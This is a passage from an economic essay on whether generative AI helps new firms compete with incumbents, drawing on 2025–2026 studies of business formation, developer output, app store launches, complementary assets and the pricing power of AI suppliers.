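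Companies that build the most capable models need far more money than they used to. In early 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round and Anthropic raised $30 billion, according to GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026). Rounds this large make total venture spending a poor guide to what an ordinary startup needs. Dominguez (2026) reports in *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* that AI companies took 82.7% of the money in US venture deals in the first nine months of the year, while the number of deals worldwide fell by 23%.

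These companies also strengthen investors' bargaining position, because an investor whom a three-person startup turns away can put the money into a model developer or its data centres instead. Large funds can do this more easily than small ones, and they control a growing part of the market. Funds of at least $500 million held 58.7% of uninvested venture money in 2025, up from 39.9% a decade earlier, according to PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025). PitchBook-NVCA (2026) found that five venture firms raised 73.1% of all new commitments in the first quarter of 2026. If the money keeps concentrating, a founder who wants a large investment will have fewer investors to ask.

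## Are more newcomers entering, and are they winning customers?

Since ChatGPT's release, people have started more businesses in industries where AI can do much of the work. Most of these new firms are very small, and there is much less evidence that they are taking customers from established ones. In consumer software, which has some of the best data, the number of new products has risen sharply but the total use of new products has not.

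### From a tax number to a working business

The fastest measure of new business in the United States is the number of applications for an Employer Identification Number, a tax number a firm needs to pay staff. People who work alone often apply too, for instance to open a business bank account. Americans filed 5.6 million applications in 2025, and the number has risen by 24% since ChatGPT's release, according to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026), which cites the trading firm Citadel Securities.

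The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) treats an application as having led to a business with employees only when that business first owes payroll tax. Counts of these businesses take years to appear, so the bureau also forecasts how many applicants will start paying employees within four quarters.

| Month | Applications | Expected to have employees within four quarters | Share |
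|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 535,041 | 31,434 | 5.9% |
| September 2026 | 534,947 | 29,022 | 5.4% |
| October 2026 | 501,609 | 27,867 | 5.6% |

September 2026 had almost as many business applications as November 2025 but 8% fewer expected employers. The first row comes from the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2025) and the second from its *Business Formation Statistics* (2026). The October figures come from *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (Nordqvist, 2026).

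The other 94% of applicants have not necessarily failed, since many never mean to hire anyone, and a consultant working alone can still take a client from a large firm. But others will never sell anything, and the application figures don't distinguish them from people who run a business alone.

*Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) found that business applications generally grew faster in sectors more exposed to AI. Across 19 broad sectors between October 2022 and March 2026, each extra point on an exposure index that runs from −2 (farming) to 2 (finance) was associated with about 15 percentage points more growth. Monthly applications rose by 46% in professional services, which are highly exposed, from about 53,000 to 77,000, but by only 7% in construction. Finance was an exception, as its applications also grew by only 7% even though it is the most exposed sector.

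Applications from people who planned to pay wages fell. For a sector with an index of zero, which is close to the average, Gallacher's estimates imply that total applications rose by 13% while those with planned wages fell by 28%. The fall was smaller in more exposed sectors, but was still about 5% at the top of the index, according to the same estimates. The growth in applications therefore came mostly from businesses with no immediate plans to employ anyone.

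AI may not be the cause, because the sectors most exposed to it are also the ones where people can most easily work from home. The two measures have a correlation of 0.91, and when Gallacher included both in a comparison of 82 narrower industries, only the remote-work measure still predicted growth. Gallacher argues that the two are hard to separate even in principle, since AI is most useful for computer work. The timing is a better reason to suspect AI, because remote work spread in 2020 but exposed sectors began to pull steadily ahead only in the spring of 2024, and the gap has widened since.

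### New firms in the industries that use AI most

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, measured exposure by what people ask Anthropic's Claude models to do. The measure has three steps:

1. Anthropic publishes the share of Claude queries that concern each of about 19,000 work tasks. The main version uses conversations from December 2024.
2. The researchers combined the tasks into a score for each of 923 occupations.
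3. They averaged the occupations' scores in each industry, weighting each occupation by its share of the industry's workers.

For example, if programmers have an exposure score of 0.5 and make up a fifth of an industry, and everyone else in it scores zero, the industry's score is 0.1. The researchers then compared industries scoring above the median with those scoring below it, both before and after the first popular generative AI tools appeared in 2022.

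Like Edlich and Slok's measure, this one is based on actual use. Claude's users are mostly early adopters, so their habits may not be typical, but an index built from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot gave similar results.

In a business directory covering 2020 to 2024, the number of new firms grew by over 20% more in industries exposed to AI than in unexposed ones. The same kind of comparison using tax-number applications showed a difference of only 3.8%, perhaps partly because those data cover about 20 broad sectors, each of which mixes exposed and unexposed industries. Gupta and colleagues, who compared whole markets as well as existing startups, found 6% more new startups in the more exposed markets. It is fairly safe to conclude that more firms are entering exposed industries, but 20% is at the high end of the estimates.

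The increase in new firms came from those that started below their industry's usual size, while the number that started above it did not change. Among startups in the Crunchbase database, those in exposed fields had about 25% fewer employees at the end of their first calendar year, and many more had only one employee.

Entry also grew more outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the main centres of venture capital, and in counties with few specialists in the new firm's industry. The optimistic argument predicts this if AI can stand in for local experts and investors. Smaller teams, however, have not spread in the same way. *Leaner Startups, More Founders* (Bowen, 2026) used payroll records from the software company Gusto and found that firms founded in 2024 in exposed sectors had about 6% fewer staff after a year than those founded in 2023, but the fall occurred only in large technology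 hubs.

Bena and colleagues also studied the founders. In exposed industries, mentions of AI skills in founders' LinkedIn profiles roughly doubled relative to other industries, while mentions of raising money and making deals fell. Some of this may be fashion, since founders in 2024 had good reason to put "AI" in their profiles. But their work histories also changed, with more founders coming from occupations that use AI heavily and fewer having been managers.

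These first-time founders already knew their line of work. They had as many years of experience as earlier founders, and their previous pay was no lower. They were more likely to come from fast-growing employers and no more likely to come from shrinking ones, so most probably left for an opportunity rather than because they lost a job. Easier entry for firms may do little for a different group, young people who cannot get a first job in an exposed occupation.

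Some of the new firms don't compete with older ones. Of the classifiable startups founded since 2023, 43% sold products built on generative AI, and some of these products had no close equivalent before. About 95% of firms selling such products rely on outside models for at least part of what they sell, so few of these startups are independent of the large AI developers.

### New companies in China

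Industries differ in many ways besides AI exposure, so *AI as "Co-founder"* compares neighbourhoods within the same city. The researchers divided China into 166,156 hexagons of about five square kilometres each. They counted a hexagon as rich in AI skills if someone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, and 10,183 qualified. They then used 12.8 million company registrations from 2021 to 2024 to test whether registrations in these hexagons rose relative to others in the same city after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT was not officially available in China, but similar Chinese models followed within months.

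The AI-rich hexagons gained about five extra new firms per quarter. Over eight quarters, that comes to

5.038 × 10,183 × 8 ≈ 410,000 firms

or 6.0% of all the companies registered in China over that time. A few very busy places have a large effect on this figure. When the researchers limited the influence of extreme values, the gain fell to between 2.5 and 3.7 firms per quarter, which would make the contribution 3–4%.

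All of the increase came from small firms, those with registered capital below 1 million yuan (about $140,000). In AI-rich hexagons, registrations of small firms rose by nearly eight per quarter, while those of larger firms fell by about three.

Some of this shift came from new people. Among founders of small firms in AI-rich areas, the share who had started another company in the previous three years fell by 2.5 percentage points. But experienced founders also started smaller companies than before, which increases the number of small firms without adding newcomers.

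China also lifted most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, so the number of new firms could have risen anyway. Comparing places within a city removes effects that the whole city shared. The researchers also found no comparable surge in areas with many patents unrelated to AI, so a general recovery in innovative districts is a less likely explanation. But business districts may still have recovered differently from the areas around them.

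Registrations show that newcomers have entered a market, but not whether anyone has bought from them. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that generative AI promotes competition.

### Solo founders and teams

Product Hunt is a website where people launch new products and visitors vote for the ones they like. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, studied more than 160,000 launches there. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and people working alone accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase. Teams still took most of the top places in the rankings.

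AI may have helped solo founders finish products without helping them make excellent ones. Or it may have drawn in people with weaker ideas, who would not have bothered when building a product took months. Product Hunt's rankings measure votes rather than sales and mostly compare newcomers with one another, so a solo founder's rank doesn't show whether they are winning customers from established firms.

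### Much more code, slightly more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year could have been using it privately. They then compared the two over the next 30 weeks.

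One study covered three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that a developer supervises; and agents that work alone. With all three, the number of saved changes to code rose by 180%, but the number of releases (finished versions that other people can use) rose by only 30%.

People often adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate the tool's measured effect. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular tool without AI. After people adopted Docker, their saved changes settled at 23% above the earlier level, compared with 109% for supervised agents, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of AI's measured effect.

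Supervised coding agents narrowed the relative gap between the least and most active developers but widened the absolute gap. The least active quarter made 217% more changes and the most active quarter 62% more. But the least active had been making only 0.4 changes a week, so they gained about one a week, while the most active gained about 13.

Demirer and colleagues modelled software as a chain of stages to explain why so little of the extra code turned into releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as checking code, fitting the pieces together and deciding what to publish. How much an increase at one stage helps the next depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which is called the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Above one, plenty of code could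 largely make up for a shortage of human effort.

Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions. If one stage's output grows by a factor *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by a factor of

[0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. The 0.75 means that a 1% increase at one stage initially adds about 0.75% at the next. The table applies the formula repeatedly to show what would happen if AI only wrote code.

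| Stage | Measured increase with all three kinds of tool | Model: amount of code doubles | Model: unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 1,630% | 100% | unlimited |
| Files changed | 290% | 43% | 59% |
| Saved changes | 180% | 25% | 32% |
| Changes proposed for review | 150% | 17% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 50% | 11% | 14% |
| Releases | 30% | 8% | 9% |

Doubling the amount of code would raise releases by 8%, and an unlimited supply would raise them by only 9%, because the time people have for the rest of the work would then limit releases. A founder who can produce code for almost nothing still has to do that other work or pay someone to do it.

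The measured increase in releases exceeds the model's limit because agents not only write code but also prepare changes for review, which reduces the work in some later stages. As AI takes over more of these stages, the gap between code and finished software should narrow.

The elasticity is a rough estimate. Demirer and colleagues fitted it to results for autocomplete alone, because autocomplete affects only the first stage, and then assumed the same value at every stage. They also held human effort fixed, although a developer who spends less time typing could spend more time checking. They treat the estimate as suggestive, and the measured drop from 180% to 30% doesn't depend on it.

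### More apps, same audience

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in the main online stores, leaving out those from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung.

| Store | New apps per month before | New apps per month in 2026 | Share of new apps that reach almost nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | rose from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | rose slightly |
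| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | rose from 18% to 31% |

An Apple app counts as reaching almost nobody if it gets fewer than 10 ratings in the first three months. The threshold is 100 downloads on Google Play and 10 on Chrome, so the percentages can't be compared between stores.

Each month's new Apple apps received roughly as many ratings in total in 2025 as in 2024, and new Android apps received roughly as many downloads. Downloads of new Chrome extensions continued an earlier fall. These totals should have risen if newcomers were drawing users away from older apps. Because there were more new apps, the average one got less use.

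This is fairly direct evidence against a wave of successful newcomers in consumer software, at least up to early 2026, but it has several gaps. Some new apps come from established developers, so the figures do not count new firms separately. The first widely used coding agents appeared only in February 2025, and an app may need more than three months to find users. The data also leave out most software sold to businesses, where a few large customers can support a new firm.

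Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or just hard to find. The difference matters to newcomers because better AI might fix a poor app, but it would not create more places at the top of search results.

Newcomers have had more effect in some other markets. Demirer and colleagues cite two studies of these. Goldberg and Lam (2026) found that generative AI greatly increased supply in a marketplace for stock images and crowded out incumbents. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that the number of new books on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Unlike in the app stores, there is evidence that readers benefited from the extra choice.

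A plausible reason for the difference is that an AI-generated picture is nearly a finished product. It needs much less testing and maintenance than software, and the marketplace shows it to the same buyers as other sellers' pictures. If that is right, newcomers should do best where AI can produce the whole product and buyers can judge it at a glance.

### What would show that incumbents are losing business?

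Even good data on new firms' sales would not settle the question. Suppose established firms sell $100 million a year in a market, and new firms then enter and sell $10 million.

| What happens in the market | New firms' sales | Established firms' sales |
|---|---|---|
| New firms find new customers | $10 million | $100 million |
| Customers switch to new firms | $10 million | $90 million |
| Customers switch, and established firms cut prices to keep the rest | $10 million | $80 million |

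The newcomers look equally successful in all three cases. In the first, incumbents lose nothing. In the third, they lose $20 million, of which $10 million goes to the newcomers and $10 million to customers. Incumbents could even cut prices before any newcomer makes a sale, to discourage entry.

Convincing evidence would have to cover newcomers and incumbents in the same markets. It would show young firms gaining a larger share of sales in markets that existed before generative AI, with bigger gains where AI exposure is higher. It would also show incumbents' sales or profit margins falling in the more exposed markets relative to the less exposed ones. The young firms would have to be taking business from older firms, not just from one another.

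None of the studies of new firms described here shows whether newcomers are taking customers from incumbents. Gupta and colleagues found higher sales at exposed startups, but those firms were founded between 2018 and 2021, and the study does not identify whose customers they won. The stock-image research comes closest because it covers both newcomers and incumbents in one market, but that market is small and unusual.

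Employment data give indirect evidence of whether newcomers are winning customers. Bena and colleagues found that employment at firms less than two years old rose by 7.4% more in exposed industries, and average earnings at those firms rose by about 5% more. Employment and earnings at older firms showed no significant change. Young firms are therefore doing real business, and the increase in their number more than made up for their smaller size. If they had taken a lot of work from older firms, those firms would probably have lost jobs. But employment is a poor guide to sales when AI lets firms produce more with the same staff, so incumbents could have gained or lost customers without changing their headcount.

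Survival matters too, because extra entry has no lasting effect if the extra firms soon close. Suppose 100 firms used to enter a market each year and half lasted five years. If AI raises entry by 20% and the survival rate falls to 42%, about 50 of each year's entrants still last five years. This could happen, since more startups failed when cloud computing made it cheaper to start one.

Gallacher expects that measuring how well new firms survive and grow will require the Census Bureau's confidential records, which follow individual firms over time. Even with those records, nobody can yet measure a five-year survival rate for firms founded after ChatGPT's release, because the oldest will not turn five until the end of 2027.

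## What advantages do established firms keep?

A new firm can enter a market with an excellent product and still make little money from it. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, Teece argues that when a product is easy to copy, the profit goes to whoever holds the complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to sell it.

The main example is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI brought to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use it, which EMI could not provide. General Electric and a company called Technicare already sold medical equipment, had good reputations for service and could copy the scanner's essential features. EMI had lost the lead by 1978 and soon left the business, even though its engineer shared a Nobel Prize for the invention. A 1977 rule that made hospitals seek approval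 for expensive equipment also hurt EMI by shrinking the market.

AI that makes products easier to copy strengthens a distributor that controls access to customers, because the distributor can turn to another developer. Suppose a product would earn $10 million, and only one distributor can reach the customers. If only one developer can make the product, neither side can earn anything without the other, and an even split gives each $5 million. If a second developer can make an equally good copy, the distributor can make the two compete and keep nearly all of the $10 million.

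A complementary asset gives its owner leverage only if it is hard to get. A factory that can make any brand of running shoe gives its owner little leverage, because the shoe company can find another one. In Teece's account, firms first compete over what the product should be. Once one design has won, they compete on price, and complementary assets matter much more. Cheap prototypes also improve an innovator's chance of finding the winning design, so AI should help newcomers most where nobody yet knows what a good product looks like.

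### What AI does to each advantage

Distribution probably becomes more valuable. Teece quotes someone in the personal computer business who complained in 1986 that makers could not get shelf space: "The point of distribution is where the profit and the power are". New apps have a similar problem in today's crowded app stores. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that powerful established firms control many of the channels a newcomer would need, such as mobile operating systems and office software.

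AI can both weaken and strengthen the advantage established firms get from proprietary data. A newcomer can rent a model that has already learned from vast amounts of text, and the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) cites research finding that much proprietary data has substitutes. A bank's or hospital's own records are harder to replace, and AI gives their owner more ways to use them. But AI can also help newcomers reach the same answer from different data. Some lenders in Africa use it to judge borrowers from phone use and transaction histories, so they can compete with banks without having formal credit records.

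AI does little to weaken the protection that regulatory licences give established firms. It can help a firm write an application, but the regulator still has to approve it. However, a licence protects its owner only while newcomers cannot compete without one, as the collapse in the price of New York taxi medallions showed.

A firm's ability to pay when its work goes wrong may become more important if clients worry about AI's mistakes. Suppose a piece of work has a 1% chance of costing the client $10 million. A promise to cover the loss is worth $100,000 on average from a firm that could pay in full, but only $10,000 from a startup with $1 million. To compete, the startup would have to charge at least $90,000 less or find an insurer to cover the rest of the loss.

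Reputation should also matter more where buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, because a polished proposal is no longer evidence of competence. It should matter less for products that buyers can judge at a glance, such as stock images.

Established firms benefit when customers find it hard to switch suppliers, and this is the advantage that AI most clearly weakens. AI can compare suppliers, move records between systems and rewrite the software that connects them. The OECD expects this to increase competition, but warns that AI recommendations could steer buyers towards particular suppliers. An AI assistant that has spent years learning how a company works could also become hard to replace.

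Easier switching does not necessarily help small firms. If customers can find the best offer more easily, the most efficient firm may win a larger share of the market, and that firm may already be the biggest.

### Cheaper entry with the same handicap

Suppose a newcomer needs $10 million to build a medical product and $5 million to win approval and customers. AI cuts the cost of building it to $1 million, but the newcomer still needs the other $5 million. An established firm can use the same AI, its existing approvals cover the new product, and it can sell the product to its existing customers.

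| | Newcomer before AI | Newcomer with AI | Established firm before AI | Established firm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the product | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Winning approval and customers | $5 million | $5 million | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $15 million | $6 million | $10 million | $1 million |

AI cuts the newcomer's entry cost by 60%. But the $5 million that AI did not reduce now makes up five-sixths of the total, up from a third. The newcomer would still need that $5 million even if AI built the product for free.

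Equal access to AI has not changed the newcomer's $5 million cost disadvantage, but it has made the disadvantage larger in relative terms. The newcomer used to spend $15 million to the established firm's $10 million, or 1.5 times as much. It now spends $6 million to the established firm's $1 million, or six times as much. If the product would earn $8 million before these costs, neither firm would have launched it before AI. Now both might, though the market may not support both.

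An established firm can have a reason not to launch a new product that would replace one it already sells. If the old product earns $7.5 million, the new one might bring in only $500,000 more and cost $1 million to launch. A newcomer has no old product to protect, which gives it an opening. That opening may be brief, because once a rival launches, the established firm will lose the old sales anyway and no longer has a reason to wait to protect them.

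Firms also differ in how much they gain from the same tool. The OECD cites an estimate that AI can handle a customer query for $0.25–$0.50, compared with $3–$6 for a person, though the estimate comes from a company that sells such systems. If the saving is $4 a query and the system costs $500,000 to set up, a firm with a million queries a year saves $4 million a year and recovers the cost in weeks. A firm with 50,000 queries a year saves $200,000 a year and takes two and a half years to recover it. Ready-made tools reduce this difference because they cost less to set up.

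Large firms are ahead in adopting AI. In 2024, 39% of large firms in OECD countries used it, compared with 12% of small ones. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) looked only at listed US companies and found that the top 5% by revenue in each industry were 11.3 percentage points more likely than the others to have adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations.

However, buying AI is easier than reorganising a company around it. Only 11% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 had built AI deeply into their business processes by 2025, and another 10% used it to produce goods or services, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026). As firms moved towards deep adoption, their profitability followed a J-shaped curve, dipping before it rose. Managers who have to report profits every quarter may be slow to accept that dip. For now, newcomers may benefit more from the slowness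 of large organisations than from the price of AI, which is much the same for everyone.

### When customers get the saving

The share of its savings from AI that an incumbent passes on to customers depends on how many firms compete, how many of them get the same savings, and which costs AI reduces.

The table uses a standard textbook model in which each firm decides how much to sell. In its hypothetical market, nobody would pay $100 for the service, and each $1 below that price brings in another thousand customers. AI cuts the cost of serving each customer from $40 to $20.

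| Market | Price before AI | Price with AI | Customers' part of the $20 saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | $70 | $60 | $10 |
| Four equal firms | $52 | $36 | $16 |
| Many equal firms | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| Many firms, but only one can use AI | $40 | about $40 | almost nothing |

Even a firm with no competitors passes on half of the saving, because extra customers are now more profitable. Its profit still rises from $900,000 to $1.6 million. In the last row, the other firms' costs have not changed, so until they can use AI too, the firm with AI only has to charge slightly less than $40 to take their customers.

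All four cases assume that the AI supplier does not take the saving from the firms that use its product. Athey and Scott Morton show that a supplier with market power can charge enough per use to keep prices from falling when labour costs fall.

Cheaper development, by contrast, gives an existing firm no reason to cut its price, because the firm pays the same amount however many customers it serves. Customers gain only if the lower cost brings in more firms. In the same market, where each customer costs $40 to serve, three firms can each cover a development cost of $225,000 a year, and the price is $55. If AI cuts the development cost to $36,000 a year, there is room for nine firms and the price falls to $46.

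The nine firms may never appear. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton distinguishes costs that technology forces on every firm from costs that firms choose to take on to attract customers, such as advertising and research. He argues that when the first kind falls, firms may spend more on the second. If each firm in the example spends the $189,000 it saves on advertising that only moves customers between firms, its fixed costs return to $225,000 and the market again has room for only three firms.

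Newcomers still face this problem when a market grows. A stronger brand or a better product brings in more revenue in a larger market, so the leading firms have reason to spend more on it, and a small firm has to match them. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found support for most of Sutton's theory. In markets where firms could compete through advertising or research, the minimum share of sales held by the few largest firms was higher than in other markets, and it fell more slowly as markets grew.

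The argument is weaker for products such as salt, where extra advertising or quality makes little difference to buyers. It should apply well to consumer apps, and to professional services where clients will pay for a trusted name. AI also makes advertisements cheaper to produce, but people have no more time to look at them, so firms may spend more to get attention.

### Large firms before generative AI

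Earlier technology helped large firms. Using US census data from 1982 onwards, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that sales had become more concentrated in most industries. Firms with more than 5,000 employees accounted for 28% of US employment in 1987 and 34% in 2016. The labour share fell most in the industries that became most concentrated.

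The explanation connects competition between firms to the division of income between capital and labour. In the model, a firm's labour share is

labour share = a / m

where *a* measures how much production depends on labour, and *m* is the firm's markup, its price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose *a* is 0.75 everywhere. An ordinary firm with a markup of 1.25 then has a labour share of 60%, and a "superstar" with a markup of 1.5 has a labour share of 50%. If superstars grow from 20% of the economy to 60%, the overall labour share falls from 58% to 54%, although neither kind of firm has changed how it divides its income.

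Autor and colleagues found that most of the fall in the labour share came from this kind of shift between firms. Productivity and innovation also grew faster in concentrating industries, so weaker competition law is unlikely to be the main cause. Tougher competition can produce superstar firms, because customers who compare prices more carefully move to the most efficient ones.

Superstars are not always old firms, though. Google, Amazon and Uber were all newcomers that became dominant, so a newcomer's success can also make a market more concentrated.

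In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues studied an earlier generation of AI. They used CVs to measure how many AI specialists US listed companies outside the technology sector employed between 2010 and 2018. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's share of AI specialists was associated with 19.5% more sales, 18.1% more employment and a 22.3% higher market value. The association was much stronger among firms that were already large. In industries that invested more in AI by the same measure, the top firm's market share rose by an extra 1.4–2.2 percentage points.

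The researchers checked whether growth had led firms to hire more specialists, rather than the reverse. They looked at firms that had long recruited from universities with strong AI research, and so could hire specialists more easily when demand took off. These firms also grew faster.

This is good evidence that AI helped large firms in the 2010s. The firms grew by developing new products. The evidence does not show that they grew by cutting staff and keeping the savings, since costs rose about as fast as sales and output per worker did not clearly change. To use AI, these firms needed scarce specialists and large amounts of their own data, whereas a small firm can now rent a capable model by the month. The results may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when expertise becomes cheap.

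### What investors and later studies found

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, measured how much of each listed company's work generative AI could help with. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, buying shares in the most exposed companies and betting against the least exposed would have earned 0.44% a day, or about 5% in total. The gain was larger among companies with more data.

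Investors evidently expected exposed companies with good data to profit from AI. But the study compares listed companies with one another, so it cannot show whether investors expected them to gain at startups' expense. A company's shares could rise because investors expected lower payrolls, better products or both.

Schubert reported in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026) that, by the end of 2024, the more exposed companies were mentioning generative AI skills in more of their job adverts. Companies that already had many technically skilled workers were more likely to turn potential uses into actual ones. Schubert suggested that industry leaders might therefore pull further ahead. This prediction is reasonable given which companies adopt AI, but it isn't evidence that the leaders have pulled further ahead.

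*AI Premium*, a July 2026 study, tracked growth in AI use through records of 380 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process). It found that companies whose shares tended to rise with that growth earned higher returns afterwards. According to a press release about the research, AlphaGalileo's *Analysis of 380 trillion AI tokens reveals how the technology is transforming financial markets*, retailers and companies with large physical assets, such as manufacturers, were among those that benefited. This fits the idea that cheap expertise makes other assets more valuable. But higher returns can also be a reward for risk, so they do not prove that AI raised these companies' profits.

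Evidence on market power is more reassuring for newcomers. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted AI other than generative AI. This is compatible with the gains in market share that Babina and colleagues found, because a firm can gain share without being able to charge more, and they found no change in markups either. For generative AI, the OECD has only descriptive evidence, which suggests opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms that were already capable. Markups did grow faster at firms with AI patents, particularly in information and communication technology, where firms often sell AI as well as use it.

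### Software companies in 2026

Established software companies are a useful test because AI makes their products cheaper to copy, but customers still face the trouble of switching. Shares in these companies fell sharply in early 2026, as investors worried that customers would use AI to build their own software or need fewer subscriptions.

A company's value can fall sharply even if it loses little business at first. Suppose a company will earn $100 million next year and investors want a 10% return. If they expect profits to shrink by 5% a year after that, the company is worth $100 million divided by 0.15, or about $667 million. If they come to expect a 15% annual decline, its value falls by 40% to $400 million, even though it has not yet lost any customers.

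Customer retention is a better measure of whether incumbents are losing business, but it changes slowly. If a company's customers are on three-year contracts, a third of which expire each year, and a third of customers leave when their contracts expire, the company loses only about 11% of its customers in the first year.

The usual measure, net revenue retention, is what last year's customers pay this year as a percentage of what they paid last year. It can fall even if every customer stays. Many companies charge for each user, so a client that cuts its staff from 50 users to 40 pays 20% less. The software company then loses revenue because its client needs fewer workers, and no newcomer gains. A drop is evidence of successful entry only if customers have moved to new suppliers. If they have built their own tools instead, the gain from the incumbent's lost revenue stays with them.

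### When well-funded firms fell behind

Money and a famous name have not always been enough for an established firm to succeed. Xerox developed many of the ideas behind the Macintosh, including the mouse and icons, but failed in office computers while Apple, a much smaller company, succeeded. EMI was a large, established company with businesses in music, film and electronics, but it was new to medical equipment and lost there because the assets it had in other markets were not the ones it needed.

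IBM's personal computer is a more complicated case. A few years after its launch in 1981, Teece treated it as a triumph of complementary assets over technology. The machine was not especially advanced, but IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984 and seemed to have overtaken Apple for good. But IBM later gave up the business. It had licensed the operating system from Microsoft, then a small company, which also supplied other computer makers. Buyers came to care more about whether a computer ran their programs than whether IBM had made it.

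These cases show that incumbents can lose when the product is still changing, or when they don't own the asset that turns out to be scarce. They do not show how often this happens, because people remember upsets. Teece also describes small innovators that larger firms defeated. Royal Crown sold the first diet cola, and Coca-Cola and Pepsi quickly copied it. Bowmar introduced the pocket calculator and went out of business after Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard entered the market.

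Generative AI had caused few such upsets by 2025. The OECD cites MIT research that found structural change, such as new market leaders or business models, in only two of nine sectors, technology and media. AI has improved greatly since then, and products in many other markets may now be easier to redesign. But an established firm that builds its new products on another company's AI model takes much the same risk as IBM did, unless it can easily switch suppliers.

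## How much of the gain goes to the companies that supply AI?

A founder who runs a startup with three people and $200,000 a year of AI, instead of ten people, relies on one supplier for work that seven employees would have done. If one of those employees had asked for too much money, the founder could have hired someone else while the other six kept working. An AI supplier can raise the price of all seven people's work at once, which employees can do only by acting together. The founder's share of the saving therefore depends on what stops the supplier from raising its price.

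### What limits the price

Suppose a task is worth $100 to a customer if the best model does it, and $85 if an open-weight model does it. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, and here that costs $2 a task, which leaves the customer $83 better off. The best model's supplier cannot charge more than $17, because at any higher price the customer would do better with the open-weight model. In general,

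highest price = extra value of the best model's work + cost of the alternative

Each row of the table assumes that the customer has only one alternative.

| Alternative to the best model | Value of its work | Its cost | Most the best model's supplier can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival model of equal quality | $100 | $5 | $5 |
| Open-weight model, slightly worse | $95 | $2 | $7 |
| Open-weight model, original example | $85 | $2 | $17 |
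| Open-weight model, much worse | $40 | $2 | $62 |
| Skilled person | $100 | $60 | $60 |

A wider quality gap or expensive switching restores the supplier's pricing power. If moving to another model adds $10 a task in testing and rewriting, the supplier can charge $10 more per task.

The last row shows what happens if AI puts skilled people out of work and they will now do the task for $45. A supplier whose only competition is these workers has to cut its price to $45 as well. Lower pay for displaced workers therefore limits what AI suppliers can charge employers.

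### If one supplier dominates

Athey and Scott Morton model an economy that buys its AI from a foreign supplier. Firms in one sector can use AI, and each sells its own variety of a product. New firms enter until profits only just cover their fixed costs. A firm that adopts AI stops employing one group of workers, who move to the other sector and lower pay there.

The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit of work and an access fee that a firm pays to use AI at all. The usage fee raises the cost of every unit a firm sells. The access fee acts as an entry cost, because in the model

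number of firms = customers' spending / [σ × (fixed cost + access fee)]

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the firms' products, or how easily customers swap one for another. Suppose customers spend $100 million, σ is 5 and each firm has fixed costs of $1 million. The market then has room for 20 firms. If the supplier adds an access fee of $1 million and spending stays the same, only 10 firms remain. The supplier collects $10 million, and the loss of variety hurts customers as much as a 19% price rise would.

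The supplier cannot raise both fees freely, because firms could go back to hiring people. With the $1 million access fee, a firm in this example adopts AI only if AI cuts the cost of each unit by at least 16%. Without an access fee, any saving is enough. A supplier that charges more for access therefore has to charge less for use, and a rule that capped only one fee would lead it to raise the other.

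In Athey and Scott Morton's model, workers whom AI replaces can suffer "double harm". Their pay may fall when cheap AI arrives. If the price of AI later rises slightly, they get no jobs back, because firms use AI for either all of this work or none of it, and the products they buy become more expensive. In many other economic models, firms would hire some of them back. Skilled workers whom firms still need alongside AI may gain when it arrives, but they too can lose if AI replaces almost all labour. The whole country can end up poorer than it was without AI if enough of the money paid for AI goes abroad.

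Athey and Scott Morton call the displaced workers unskilled, but professionals would face the same pressures if AI replaced them. Their paper describes what a powerful supplier could do in theory and does not estimate how likely that is. They assume that the supplier's profits leave the country, which fits countries with no AI industry of their own. They argue that this is also a fair approximation where the profits stay at home but reach few people.

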